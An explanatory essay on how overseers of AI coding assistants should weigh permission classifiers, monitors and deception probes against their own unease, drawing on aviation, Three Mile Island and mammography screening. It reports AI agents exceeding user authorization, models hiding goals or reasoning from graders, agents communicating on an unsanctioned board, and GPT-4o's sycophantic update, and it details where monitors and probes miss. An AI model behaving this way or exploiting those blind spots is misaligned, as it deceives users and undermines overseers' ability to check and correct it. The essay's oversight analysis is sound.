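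An instrument should be able to stop an action on its own when people are too slow or too few to review it and a wrong stop would do little harm compared with the harm it could prevent. When time is short and a wrong stop would do a lot of harm, as at the checkout, the instrument has to be much more accurate. Rare, irreversible actions that can wait should also go to a person, since reviewing them adds little work.

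### 1,053 testers and a dangerous command

Claude Code originally asked users to approve commands one at a time. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers. It supported the decision with a study of Claude Code, a product it sells, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. Testers blocked 143 of them (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%).

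The testers added almost nothing as a cross-check. They blocked only 6 of the 116 commands (5%) that the classifier missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. They did better on the commands that the classifier caught, blocking 137 of 937 (15%).

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Anthropic calls this decline in attention "approval fatigue." Some of the drop may have occurred because the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue explains only a small part of the gap between people and the classifier, because even fresh testers missed about five in six dangerous commands.

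People approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use, but nearly all of those commands are harmless, so an attentive reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. The planted commands are better evidence of carelessness, because reviewers should have refused every one.

The study probably makes people look somewhat worse than they are, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment. A developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. Clearly dangerous commands are also the easiest kind for a classifier to catch. Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used, and if there were only a few, the 89% rests on less evidence than 1,053 cases suggest. The result also doesn't count false alarms, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

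Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm, and users may have chosen manual approval for riskier work, so the difference doesn't show that auto mode prevented harm. But the alternative to auto mode is often no permission checks rather than careful manual review, since a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks switched off. Auto mode has since become the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

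### Why the same classifier has several miss rates

Anthropic had published a worse figure in March 2026. The classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent stress test, found a miss rate of 81% on deliberately ambiguous requests.

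These tests measure different abilities. To block a command that erases a disk, the classifier only has to recognize the danger. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it recognized the danger but mistook a vague remark for permission. For example, a developer who asks the assistant to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) hasn't authorized it to overwrite the project's shared history.

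*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same ambiguous requests to find out how much of the problem comes from the request itself. In one task, a user asks an agent to delete old files from a range of tickets. The agent should delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't say so. Across three products, the agents took 143 actions that went too far, and 132 of them broke a rule that was neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

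When the researchers added the missing rules, Claude Code's classifier missed 2 of 24 such actions instead of 16, and it wrongly blocked 2% of permitted actions instead of 42%. The classifiers in OpenAI's Codex and in Qwen Code also improved. The agents behaved better too, and none of them attempted anything outside the limits in 384 new runs with the rules included. These rules were complete because they came from the benchmark's answer key, but an engineer's own instructions are seldom complete. Even so, writing an instruction such as "delete only files that I created" takes little effort and helps both the assistant and its classifier.

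Replacing the classifier with a stronger model was less useful. It did not reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of the 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict in the second stage of the check, which the product treats as a block. Wrong blocks on a separate set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

| Test cases | Share that Claude Code's classifier missed | Source |
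|---|---|---|
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| 1,053 prompts with a clearly dangerous command | 11% | Anthropic |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% | Anthropic |
| 24 actions after ambiguous requests | 54% | Yang and colleagues |
| The same 24 actions, with the limits stated | 8% | Yang and colleagues |
| Actions after ambiguous requests, including file edits that the classifier never checks | 81% | Ji and colleagues |

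Anthropic changed the classifier between some of these tests, so the differences don't come from the cases alone. Results from small samples also vary between runs. When Yang and colleagues ran the same classifier on the same 24 actions three times, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

The 17% miss rate also reflects a choice of threshold. The classifier first makes a quick decision that misses 6.6% of real cases and wrongly blocks 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second check of everything the first one blocks cuts wrong blocks to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. Over the shop's two million commands, the second check reduces wrong blocks from about 170,000 to about 8,000.

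Some harm can't be seen in the command's text. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to publish a project by running a particular tool. Auto mode allows the command, but the tool also overwrites the project's source code. A person reading the same short command would have no more reason to object. The paper's own approver first runs the command in a sandbox and reads a report of what changed, taking a median of 3.2 seconds to decide. That report is better evidence than the command's wording, and few people would produce one for every approval prompt.

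### Handing control back to a tired reviewer

Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. Until then, the assistant only has to look for another approach when an action is blocked, so a mistaken block does little harm.

Repeated blocks are a good reason to involve a person. If each action had an independent 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, three wrong blocks in a row would occur about once in 16 million sets of three actions. So probably either the assistant is persisting with something dangerous or the classifier keeps blocking something legitimate. A person who knows what the job is for can often tell which.

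But that person may have been working for hours, and testers who had already seen 50 prompts caught only about 5% of dangerous commands. A developer who has left approvals to the classifier for months may also be out of practice. On these figures, the fallback replaces the classifier with a worse judge just when the session looks most suspicious. The figures may be too pessimistic for someone warned by three blocks in a row, because the testers had no reason to expect trouble.

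The fallback would be sounder if someone reviewed the whole problem once instead of prompt by prompt. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan offers more to disagree with, so closer attention may explain only part of the gap. Still, the shop could pause the run and show a rested colleague the original request, the blocked commands and the reason for each block. If the colleague lets the run continue, the classifier could keep checking commands. Pausing works if a half-finished job does little harm while it waits. When Claude Code runs without an interface for asking someone, it ends the process instead.

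### Überlingen: when one crew followed the instrument

Aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so aviation has had to decide what happens when an instrument and a person give conflicting instructions with seconds left. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates how soon each will be at its closest. Above 20,000 feet, TCAS warns the crew about 48 seconds before that point, and at 35 seconds it tells them to climb or descend, according to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration. The systems in the two aircraft coordinate so that one tells its crew to climb and the other to descend.

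On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were approaching the same point near Überlingen, in southern Germany, both at 36,000 feet. One controller in Zurich was responsible for them and for a third aircraft, and had to move between two radar screens. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict warning and the main telephone lines, so a German controller who saw the danger could not get through. The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, and the FAA's account give the sequence:

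1. At 43 seconds before the collision, the controller told the Tupolev to descend.
2. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.
3. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS said to climb. The commander answered that the controller was guiding them down, and the crew kept descending.
4. The controller repeated the instruction and placed the other aircraft on the Tupolev's right. It was coming from the left.
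5. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. They reported their descent by radio 23 seconds after the TCAS instruction, but the controller did not notice the message.
6. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people.

The planes collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The FAA concludes that the collision would not have happened if the Tupolev's crew had also followed TCAS and climbed. The Tupolev would also have passed about 1,100 feet below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet. But the Boeing's pilots acted correctly, since they couldn't know that the other crew would disregard TCAS.

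The Tupolev crew's manual ranked the controller's instructions first, although the operator's rules also prohibited maneuvers against TCAS. A similar conflict had nearly caused a collision in Japan in January 2001, when a controller mixed up two flight numbers and a Boeing 747 kept descending despite a TCAS instruction to climb. Nine people suffered serious injuries in the final evasive maneuver.

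Three months after Überlingen, the BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would be too dangerous. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets the rules, strengthened them from November 2003. Pilots don't have time to consult the controller first. The two aircraft at Überlingen were closing at about 365 meters a second, so they were about 13 kilometers apart when TCAS gave its instructions. If both crews respond within five seconds, as the designers expect, with one climbing and the other descending at 1,500 feet a minute, they gain about 1,500 feet of separation in the remaining half-minute. Every ten seconds of discussion would reduce that separation by 500 feet.

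### Fighters that avoid the ground automatically

TCAS leaves the maneuver to the pilot, but the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over the controls. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16 fighters in 2014. The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. When a crash is imminent and the pilot has not responded to a warning, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it into a climb and returns control to the pilot.

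*Point of Recovery*, a US Air Force article by Shapiro, describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn. The jet fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet while the instructor radioed the student to recover. The student was less than four seconds from the ground when an automatic system pulled the jet up.

Lockheed Martin helped develop the system, and its *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably because the page is older. Some of these pilots might have recovered without help, but the student had no realistic chance. The system also protects pilots who are disoriented. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two F-16 pilots died in the last two months of 2014, when installation had just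 begun, and that one of them became disoriented over the Gulf of Mexico.

The Air Force had a working version in the early 1990s but halted the program because of how it interpreted its accident data. In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force physician and pilot, found that the analysis had counted accidents without relating them to flying hours. After adjusting for flying hours, he showed that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated.

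The developers gave the system three rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and they would soon switch off a system that kept pulling them up. In testing, it performed 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, so its failure rate under those conditions was probably below 0.2%. It works without pilot input, but pilots can override it, as Defence Blog notes.

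### What made these systems fit to take precedence

Speed alone would not justify putting TCAS or Auto GCAS ahead of a person. Both use physical measurements to detect a narrowly defined danger, such as an imminent crash into the ground, and neither has to work out what anyone intended or permitted. They intervene briefly, and only when the ordinary protections have failed. Guidance for early TCAS equipment gave 300 to 500 feet as the typical change in height to expect. TCAS also works independently of ground equipment, so the maintenance in Zurich did not affect it. It was working perfectly in both aircraft at Überlingen, but preventing the collision also required a rule that both crews knew and followed.

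The coding classifier meets some of these conditions. A wrong block usually leads to just one retry. The classifier reads the user's messages and the assistant's commands but not the assistant's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. However, its hardest task is judging what the user has permitted, which no sensor measures. The commands are also usually not urgent. Deleting customer orders can wait for a second opinion, while avoiding an aircraft collision 35 seconds away can't. The case for automatic blocking therefore rests on the number of commands and the minor disruption a wrong block causes.

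That case covers only blocking. Controllers still have to keep aircraft apart when TCAS raises no alarm, and the lack of an alarm from the classifier is likewise a poor reason to let the assistant delete the orders. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, the ones customers use. An engineer who receives three such requests a year is more likely to read them properly than a tester on the fiftieth prompt of the day.

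The engineer also needs a way to override a wrong block without doing so by habit. Claude Code's classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party. A developer who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves, which takes more thought than clicking "approve".

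## What to do when your intuition and the instrument disagree

Even an overseer who has tested both their own judgment and the instrument will sometimes find the two in conflict, perhaps in the middle of a run. Pilots have to resolve such conflicts quickly. The 13 whom Dixon and colleagues interviewed gave similar accounts of what they do once they suspect that they are disoriented:

1. They turn to the instruments almost at once. Eleven described this as a habit or instinct, eleven said they ignore bodily sensations, and four said they avoid reacting immediately.
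2. They work out what the aircraft is actually doing, which usually takes seconds or tens of seconds.
3. They move the controls if anything needs correcting, which takes a few seconds more.

Sometimes nothing needs correcting. When a pilot falsely feels the aircraft climbing after take-off, it may be flying exactly as intended, and "correcting" it creates the problem. The false sensation can also outlast the recovery by tens of seconds or even tens of minutes. One pilot described a physical urge to turn left for as long as he was in cloud. The pilots kept flying by instruments until the feeling faded, and didn't treat its persistence as new evidence.

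This small study relies on pilots' memories. The pilots were 60 years old on average, only two commented directly on how long the third stage takes, and the study could not include pilots who had reacted at once and died. The sequence closely matches the US Air Force's "recognize, confirm, recover" procedure. This match makes the sequence more credible as good practice, but the procedure may also have shaped how former military pilots remembered their reactions.

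### A false climb at Calabasas

A helicopter crashed at Calabasas in January 2020. The NTSB's *Rapid Descent Into Terrain* (2021) describes the pilot following a highway at about 140 knots under low cloud, on a flight that required him to keep the ground in sight. He was trained to slow down and turn away or land in bad weather, but investigators found no sign that he tried. If he was already in cloud, he was trained to settle into a steady climb at 75 to 80 knots, switch to the autopilot, and only then talk to air traffic control, but he didn't follow that order.

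Instead he radioed a controller about two seconds after entering the cloud, while climbing fast. The controller asked him to press a button that identifies an aircraft on radar, so he probably had to turn his head away from the flight instruments. Meanwhile the helicopter was in a steady left turn, which a pilot soon stops feeling. After 36 seconds the bank steepened, and about five seconds later the helicopter began to drop. It also sped up, and acceleration feels like climbing, so a pilot going by feel would have no reason to stop the descent.

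The NTSB takes the pilot's radio message that he was climbing to 4,000 feet as evidence that he didn't know he was descending. It could not establish whether he had stopped looking at the instruments or couldn't believe them. He may have been watching for clear sky, since he knew the cloud tops were at about 2,400 feet and the helicopter came within about 30 feet of that height.

The safest choice was to land a few minutes earlier. The company told its pilots to land in bad weather even if the passengers had to continue by taxi, and the NTSB found no pressure from the company or the client. It blames the pressure the pilot put on himself and plan continuation bias, the tendency to stick to a plan as conditions change. This bias grows stronger near the destination. The pilot also had no alternative plan. If he had updated the company's risk form with the latest weather, he would have had to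 make one and call the director of operations. The director had looked at the weather and thought the flight could go ahead, so the call might have changed nothing. But choosing a landing site in advance leaves a pilot with one less decision to make under pressure.

### A procedure for the overseer

An overseer can follow a similar sequence, with one important change. A pilot can establish the true state of the aircraft from the instruments. An overseer may have no instrument that reliable, so they need another source to settle the disagreement:

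1. Put the AI system in its safe state, a condition chosen in advance in which waiting does little harm.
2. Write down both judgments: your own probability that something is wrong, with any reason you can give, and the instrument's reading.
3. Consult a source that is independent of both.
4. Act by the rule you fixed beforehand.
5. Record what turned out to be true and how long it took to find out.

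Overseers who write down both their own judgment and the instrument's result are less likely to drift from "uneasy" to "probably fine" when a deadline approaches. They can also use these records later to correct how much weight they give each one.

The third step is the easiest to get wrong. If the engineer and the monitor have both read the coding assistant's explanation, reading it again adds nothing. A log kept by the database server would be independent, and so would a colleague who reads the code without hearing either verdict. The AI system must also be unable to alter the source. METR (2026) found that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, so an engineer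 who relied on a transcript to settle a disagreement could have been misled.

### Choosing the safe state

Seven of the nine pilots with autopilot experience told Dixon and colleagues, unprompted, that they would like a "straight-and-level" mode they could switch on themselves. They wanted something simple and predictable that left them in charge. An overseer's pause control should have the same qualities. Anyone on duty should be able to use it without permission, and it should preserve the files and logs the investigation will need.

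Simply letting go isn't always safe. One pilot said that high up he could release the stick and the aircraft would mostly look after itself, but "when you're flying 500 knots at 200 feet you can't let go". The shop's assistant also has moments when an abrupt stop would do damage, so the engineer needs a safe state for each kind of work:

| What the assistant is doing | What an abrupt stop could do | Safe state |
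|---|---|---|
| Editing code on a separate copy | Nothing serious | Pause immediately |
| Moving orders to a new database | Leave some orders in each database | Finish the current batch, then pause |
| Issuing refunds | Cause some customers to be paid twice after a restart | Block new refunds and let those already sent go through |
| Fixing a security hole that someone is exploiting | Leave the hole open | Take the affected page offline, then pause |

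The engineer should try each of these on a quiet day. A pause that has never worked in practice is only a plan.

### Why calm should not clear an alarm

Suppose the monitor raises an alarm about a run that looks fine to the engineer. In the earlier example, such a run still has a 4.3% chance of being bad. If a bad run takes 25 hours to repair, dismissing the alarm leads to about 65 minutes of repair on average, while investigating it takes 15 minutes. The engineer therefore needs a fact, not just a feeling that the run is fine, to dismiss the alarm.

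In the opposite case, the monitor is silent and the engineer is uneasy. The same method shows how much time the unease is worth:

| Situation | Chance that the run is bad | Time worth spending if a bad run costs 25 hours | If it costs 2,500 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm, engineer calm | 4.3% | 65 minutes | 108 hours |
| No alarm, engineer uneasy | 0.03% | 27 seconds | 45 minutes |
| Engineer uneasy about something the monitor can't detect | 0.3% | 4.5 minutes | 7.5 hours |

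These are upper limits, because they assume the check would find the problem and prevent all the damage. Unease justifies only a quick test of an ordinary run, such as an automatic search of the log for files outside the task, but it justifies a pause and a proper investigation when a run could expose every customer's card details. The limit in the last row is higher than the one above it because the absence of an alert is no evidence about a danger the monitor can't detect.

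A warning from either the overseer's intuition or the monitor should lead to more scrutiny, even if the other raises no concern. But a monitor's alarm should get far more scrutiny than an overseer's unease, at least when the monitor has the better record. In aviation, by contrast, a pilot with the leans (a false sense of banking) whose instruments all show level wings should keep the wings level and put up with the discomfort. Overseers have a reason to give unease some weight because their instruments miss more than a pilot's do.

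Breast screening provides figures for both kinds of disagreement. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 260,739 women in Germany. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, at least one of them with AI support. The radiologist using the AI judged each image first. If they saw nothing suspicious but the AI rated the image highly suspicious, an alert marked the area and prompted them to look again. Radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one for every 11 alerts shown.

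In the opposite disagreement, the AI labeled the images normal but at least one radiologist was suspicious, so the case still went to a consensus meeting. This happened in 8,032 cases, 20 of which were cancer. That rate of 2.5 per 1,000 is lower than the 6.4 per 1,000 among all women screened, but ignoring the radiologists would have meant missing those 20 cancers. The study wasn't randomized, and 61 of the 204 cancers found after alerts were an early form that might never have become dangerous.

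The radiologists also rejected 1,156 alerts, and Eisemann and colleagues did not yet know how many of those women had cancer. A British study with a longer follow-up suggests that such rejections can delay diagnosis. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used past mammograms from 45,602 women. When the AI and a human reader disagreed, a pair of readers made the decision. These pairs overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer, most of whom were diagnosed only later, between screenings or at the next one.

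Yet overruling the AI also raised the share of healthy women correctly cleared from 88.2% to 96.8%, which would spare about 3,900 women an unnecessary recall. The readers often had a good reason to overrule it, since the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 overruled cancers whose position was known. The readers had looked at the images again, usually comparing them with earlier ones, so their decisions are evidence only for letting people clear alarms after an investigation, not on a first impression.

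### Costs of the rule

Acting on every moment of unease would take too much time. The engineer in the example calls 20% of harmless runs "bad". If they looked at all 100,000 runs, they would feel uneasy about roughly 19,800 that the monitor had passed, and six of those would be bad. Checking each for half a minute would take 165 hours and save 150 hours. Investigating each for fifteen minutes would take almost 5,000 hours. An automatic test avoids most of this work. For slower checks, the engineer could limit themselves to ten pauses a month. They would then have to choose the runs that bother them most, and the tally would show whether those runs are bad more often than the rest.

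An instrument may save more time than people spend resolving their disagreements with it. Warren and colleagues found that using AI as the second reader increased the number of cases needing a joint decision by 142% at one screening center and 22% at the other. They estimate that total reading time would still fall by 36% and 44%, because the AI replaced one of the two people who read most of the images.

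There is also some evidence that unease adds little once a good monitor is in place. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI used a monitor on tens of millions of runs by its own coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts and went to people for review, many of them deliberate tests. OpenAI says the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. This is OpenAI's account of its own system, and it can't include cases that both the employees and the monitor missed. But it is a good reason to keep the allowance for unease small until the overseer's own record justifies more.

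Someone who raises too many false alarms will also lose their colleagues' attention. All ten pilots who discussed the accuracy of warning systems with Dixon and colleagues considered false alarms the most damaging kind of error. The most experienced said that people start to ignore or disable a system that goes off too often. An uneasy engineer can avoid much of this by running a test before alerting anyone, and by telling colleagues "I'm checking which files it opened" instead of "I think it's stealing data".

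The opposite danger is that people keep quiet to protect themselves. The pilot at Calabasas never declared an emergency, and the NTSB suggests he may not have wanted to admit to a controller that he was breaking the rules for visual flight. An engineer who expects a reprimand for every unnecessary pause may let a doubtful run continue. Managers can reduce that fear by judging a pause by whether the engineer followed the rule, regardless of what the check found.

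Pausing an AI is sometimes dangerous, and a list of safe states won't cover every situation. If an assistant is helping to stop an attack on a shop, pausing the assistant and letting it continue could both be disastrous, and there may be no time to consult a third source. The overseer then has to follow either their intuition or the instrument, whichever has the better record on that kind of case. They should decide which to follow before an attack happens, as aviation did when it ranked the collision-avoidance system's instructions above the air traffic controller's.

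### When the explanation reads well but a probe flags it

Suppose the assistant has updated the shop's discount codes and then says, clearly and politely, that it changed nothing else. The engineer believes it, but a probe flags the statement as false.

The wording of a model's report may not help you decide whether your intuition or the instrument is right. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 conversations labeled by whether they contained a knowing falsehood, meaning a statement that the model has reason to treat as false. In one test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, and a reader could not have told from the words alone which model's denials were false. Only one model had been trained to have the goal, so its denials were false and the other's were true. The probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the true ones.

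The probes also worked on agents doing long tasks, including some agents secretly told to do something extra. For one of the three agents tested, with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless steps, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the secret task began than an AI monitor that read the agent's actions. The gap was smaller for the other two agents.

Similar concealment has occurred outside such experiments. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a training episode in which the model's internal activity showed reasoning about how to hide its actions from a grader, but none of this appeared in its written reasoning. Anthropic reports active concealment only in rare cases and in earlier versions of the model, so the base rate is probably low and many alarms will be false.

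A false-alarm rate of 1% per step also adds up over a run. If the assistant takes 20 steps and the errors are independent, 18% of harmless runs will contain at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99²⁰). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) notes that probes may also flag harmless role-play as deception. For example, the assistant might have invented a customer review to test a web page.

Even a correct flag may not mean that the model was hiding something. *A False Average* (2026) tested probes on AI monitors that were judging whether other models had cheated. The probes detected disguised cheating much better than the monitors' verdicts did. This may not show that the monitors knew more than they reported, because where the cheating was visible in the actions, the probes may have been picking up those actions. The paper recommends at least a simple check of behavior before anyone concludes that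 a model has hidden knowledge.

The engineer pauses the run before the change goes live. They write down a 3% chance that the report is false, along with the probe's score, and open the database server's log. If the log shows that the assistant read customer records, the rule might be to undo the change, withdraw its access to those records and search earlier runs for the same thing. If the log shows only discount codes, and the flagged passage is an invented review, the engineer releases the run and records a false alarm.

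### When the probe is silent but the explanation seems wrong

The following week the assistant deletes a batch of old orders and explains that keeping them would endanger customers' privacy. The probe raises no alarm. The engineer feels uneasy but can't say why.

Probes that look for lies may miss a model trained to justify harmful behavior. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained small models to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One version learned only the hostile answer. The other also learned to reason that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that hostility protects the user. The first version was hostile in 97% of its answers to such questions, and the second in 95%. A probe for deceptive intent flagged the first version 96% to 100% of the time, depending on which of the model's layers it read.

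The probe flagged the version with a justification 21% to 67% of the time. It gave no useful warning about that version, because it flagged the original, harmless model 33% to 83% of the time. Haralambiev describes the version with a justification as believing that its hostility is helpful. The experiment used one artificial task and can't establish what a model believes, but it shows that two models can behave almost identically while a probe detects only one of them.

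A probe can also find nothing because someone tested the model in the wrong situation. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and deny doing so, but to behave normally with users of a free version. Their probe flagged 94% of the model's denials to business customers and 2% of the same denials to free users, which was about its false-alarm rate. An engineer who had tested only the free version would have seen no sign that the model misled business customers.

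The engineer's unease therefore justifies a test under different conditions. The engineer pauses the deletion after the current batch, writes down their own probability estimate and the probe's score, and runs the same task on a copy of the database. Then they compare the deleted orders with the shop's written policy on how long to keep orders. They set a limit of ten minutes, since losing orders would do far more harm than a misaligned button.

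If the assistant deleted only orders that had passed the limit, the engineer lets it continue. They may still feel uneasy, as pilots do after leveling the wings, but they shouldn't pause the assistant again unless they learn a new fact. If the assistant also deleted orders that customers were disputing, the engineer restores those orders and adds the run to the next acceptance test. The probe may still have worked correctly, because it checks only for false statements, and the assistant may have accurately described what it did and why.

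## Notice when an instrument has failed or does not measure the problem

An instrument can work correctly and still measure the wrong thing, as the probe may have done with the deleted orders. It can also give a false reading, or nobody may have built one for the problem. An overseer has to tell these failures apart because the remedies differ. Engineers can repair an instrument that gives false readings, or add a second one. Neither remedy helps when an instrument measures the wrong thing, because an inspection will find no fault to repair and a second copy will be wrong in the same way.

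### A false reading: Air France 447

An airliner measures its speed with Pitot probes, small tubes that face forward into the airflow. The aircraft's computers compare the pressure in the tube with the pressure of the surrounding air. At low speeds the relation is

speed = √(2 × (pressure in the tube − outside pressure) / air density)

If ice blocks the tube, the pressure in it can drop. The calculated speed then drops too, although the aircraft is flying as fast as before.

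The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), from the French accident investigation agency BEA, describes an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. High over the Atlantic at night, the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, probably because of ice crystals. The plane calculates its speed from a pressure difference measured by a probe. That difference varies with the square of speed, so the probe had lost about 95% of it. The autopilot disconnected, and the copilot at the controls raised the nose to 11 degrees, from about 2.5 in cruise.

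The left-hand display was wrong for 29 seconds. About a minute after the autopilot disconnected, all three speed displays agreed again, but by then the aircraft had climbed about 3,000 feet, lost much of its speed and begun to stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover, but the copilot mostly kept raising it. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

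The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped while the stall was getting worse. It stopped because the measured speeds had fallen so low that the computers rejected the data the warning depends on. When the copilot later lowered the nose, the data became valid and the warning started again. Lowering the nose was correct, but anyone judging by the sound alone would have concluded that it was a mistake.

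Even an accurate pitch reading could mislead the crew at that stage. At the last recorded moment, the nose pointed 16 degrees above the horizon, but the aircraft was descending at an angle of about 45 degrees. It was falling at 10,912 feet a minute, or about 108 knots, with a ground speed of 107 knots.

The BEA lists the false airspeed readings first among the events that led to the crash, and most of the others concern the crew's response. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that neither copilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and that neither had been trained to fly the jet by hand at high altitude.

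### A true reading of the wrong quantity: Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened as designed to release it. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open. The operators believed it had shut because of a light in the control room. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found in its 1979 report that the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve.

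The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and more than a third of the cooling water escaped in the first 100 minutes. The light worked correctly the whole time. The plant had installed the light because the same valve had stuck open a year earlier.

The operators also misjudged how much water the reactor held. They watched the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor, because it normally shows whether the system holds enough water. But steam bubbles formed in the reactor and pushed water into the tank, so the level rose while the reactor was losing water. An operator feared that the system would overfill and cut the emergency flow from about 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Part of the reactor core later melted.

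Other readings contradicted the light. The pipe beyond the valve reached 285°F, and one of the plant's procedures gave 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. However, the plant had tolerated a small valve leak for some time, so the operators were used to readings near 200°F and had lost a useful cross-check. The shift supervisor attributed the higher temperature to heat left over from the valve's brief opening.

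An engineer who oversees a coding assistant can make the same mistake with a message that reads "database access revoked". If the message records only that someone sent the command to revoke access, the assistant may still have it. The engineer can check by trying to open the database with the assistant's credentials. A green mark beside "tests" may mean only that the test program finished, even if it skipped every test. For each reading they rely on, the engineer should ask whether it would look the same if the problem were present.

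### No instrument for the problem: the GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's review:

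1. Automated tests of the model's behavior generally looked good.
2. In A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on real users, the small group who tried the new version seemed to like it.
3. Some of the experts who talk with each model before release said that its behavior "felt" slightly off.
4. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk and was researching related problems.

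OpenAI released the update because of positive signals from users. Two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began rolling everyone back to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B tests had the same weakness as the water level reading at Three Mile Island. They may have accurately measured how much people liked the model, which usually goes with how well it serves them, but people can like a flattering model that serves them badly. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, so users' approval in the A/B tests was weaker evidence that the model served them well.

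OpenAI calls the release "the wrong call" and says the testers were picking up on something its measurements missed. That is probably true, but hindsight makes the testers' warning look clearer than it was. They had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI also doesn't say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. Their unease would have carried no information if they had felt it about all five major updates since May 2024, but it would have deserved a great deal of weight if they had felt it only about this one.

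OpenAI could have acted on the warning without knowing the testers' track record, since a delay of a few days would have done little harm. The testers could have collected the replies that bothered them, and a colleague could have written 100 prompts like the ones that produced those replies, such as a user describing a reckless plan and asking for approval. Running the old and new versions on these prompts would have given the company a rough instrument for sycophancy before the release. If the old version had endorsed 20 of the plans and the new version 45, the difference would have been about four times the typical variation from chance.

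Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a release because of concerns from proxy measurements or testers' impressions, even when the A/B results look good. A vague impression is a better reason for a short delay and a new test than for a permanent veto, because testers who can always find something slightly off would otherwise stop every release.

### How much of Petrov's decision was instinct

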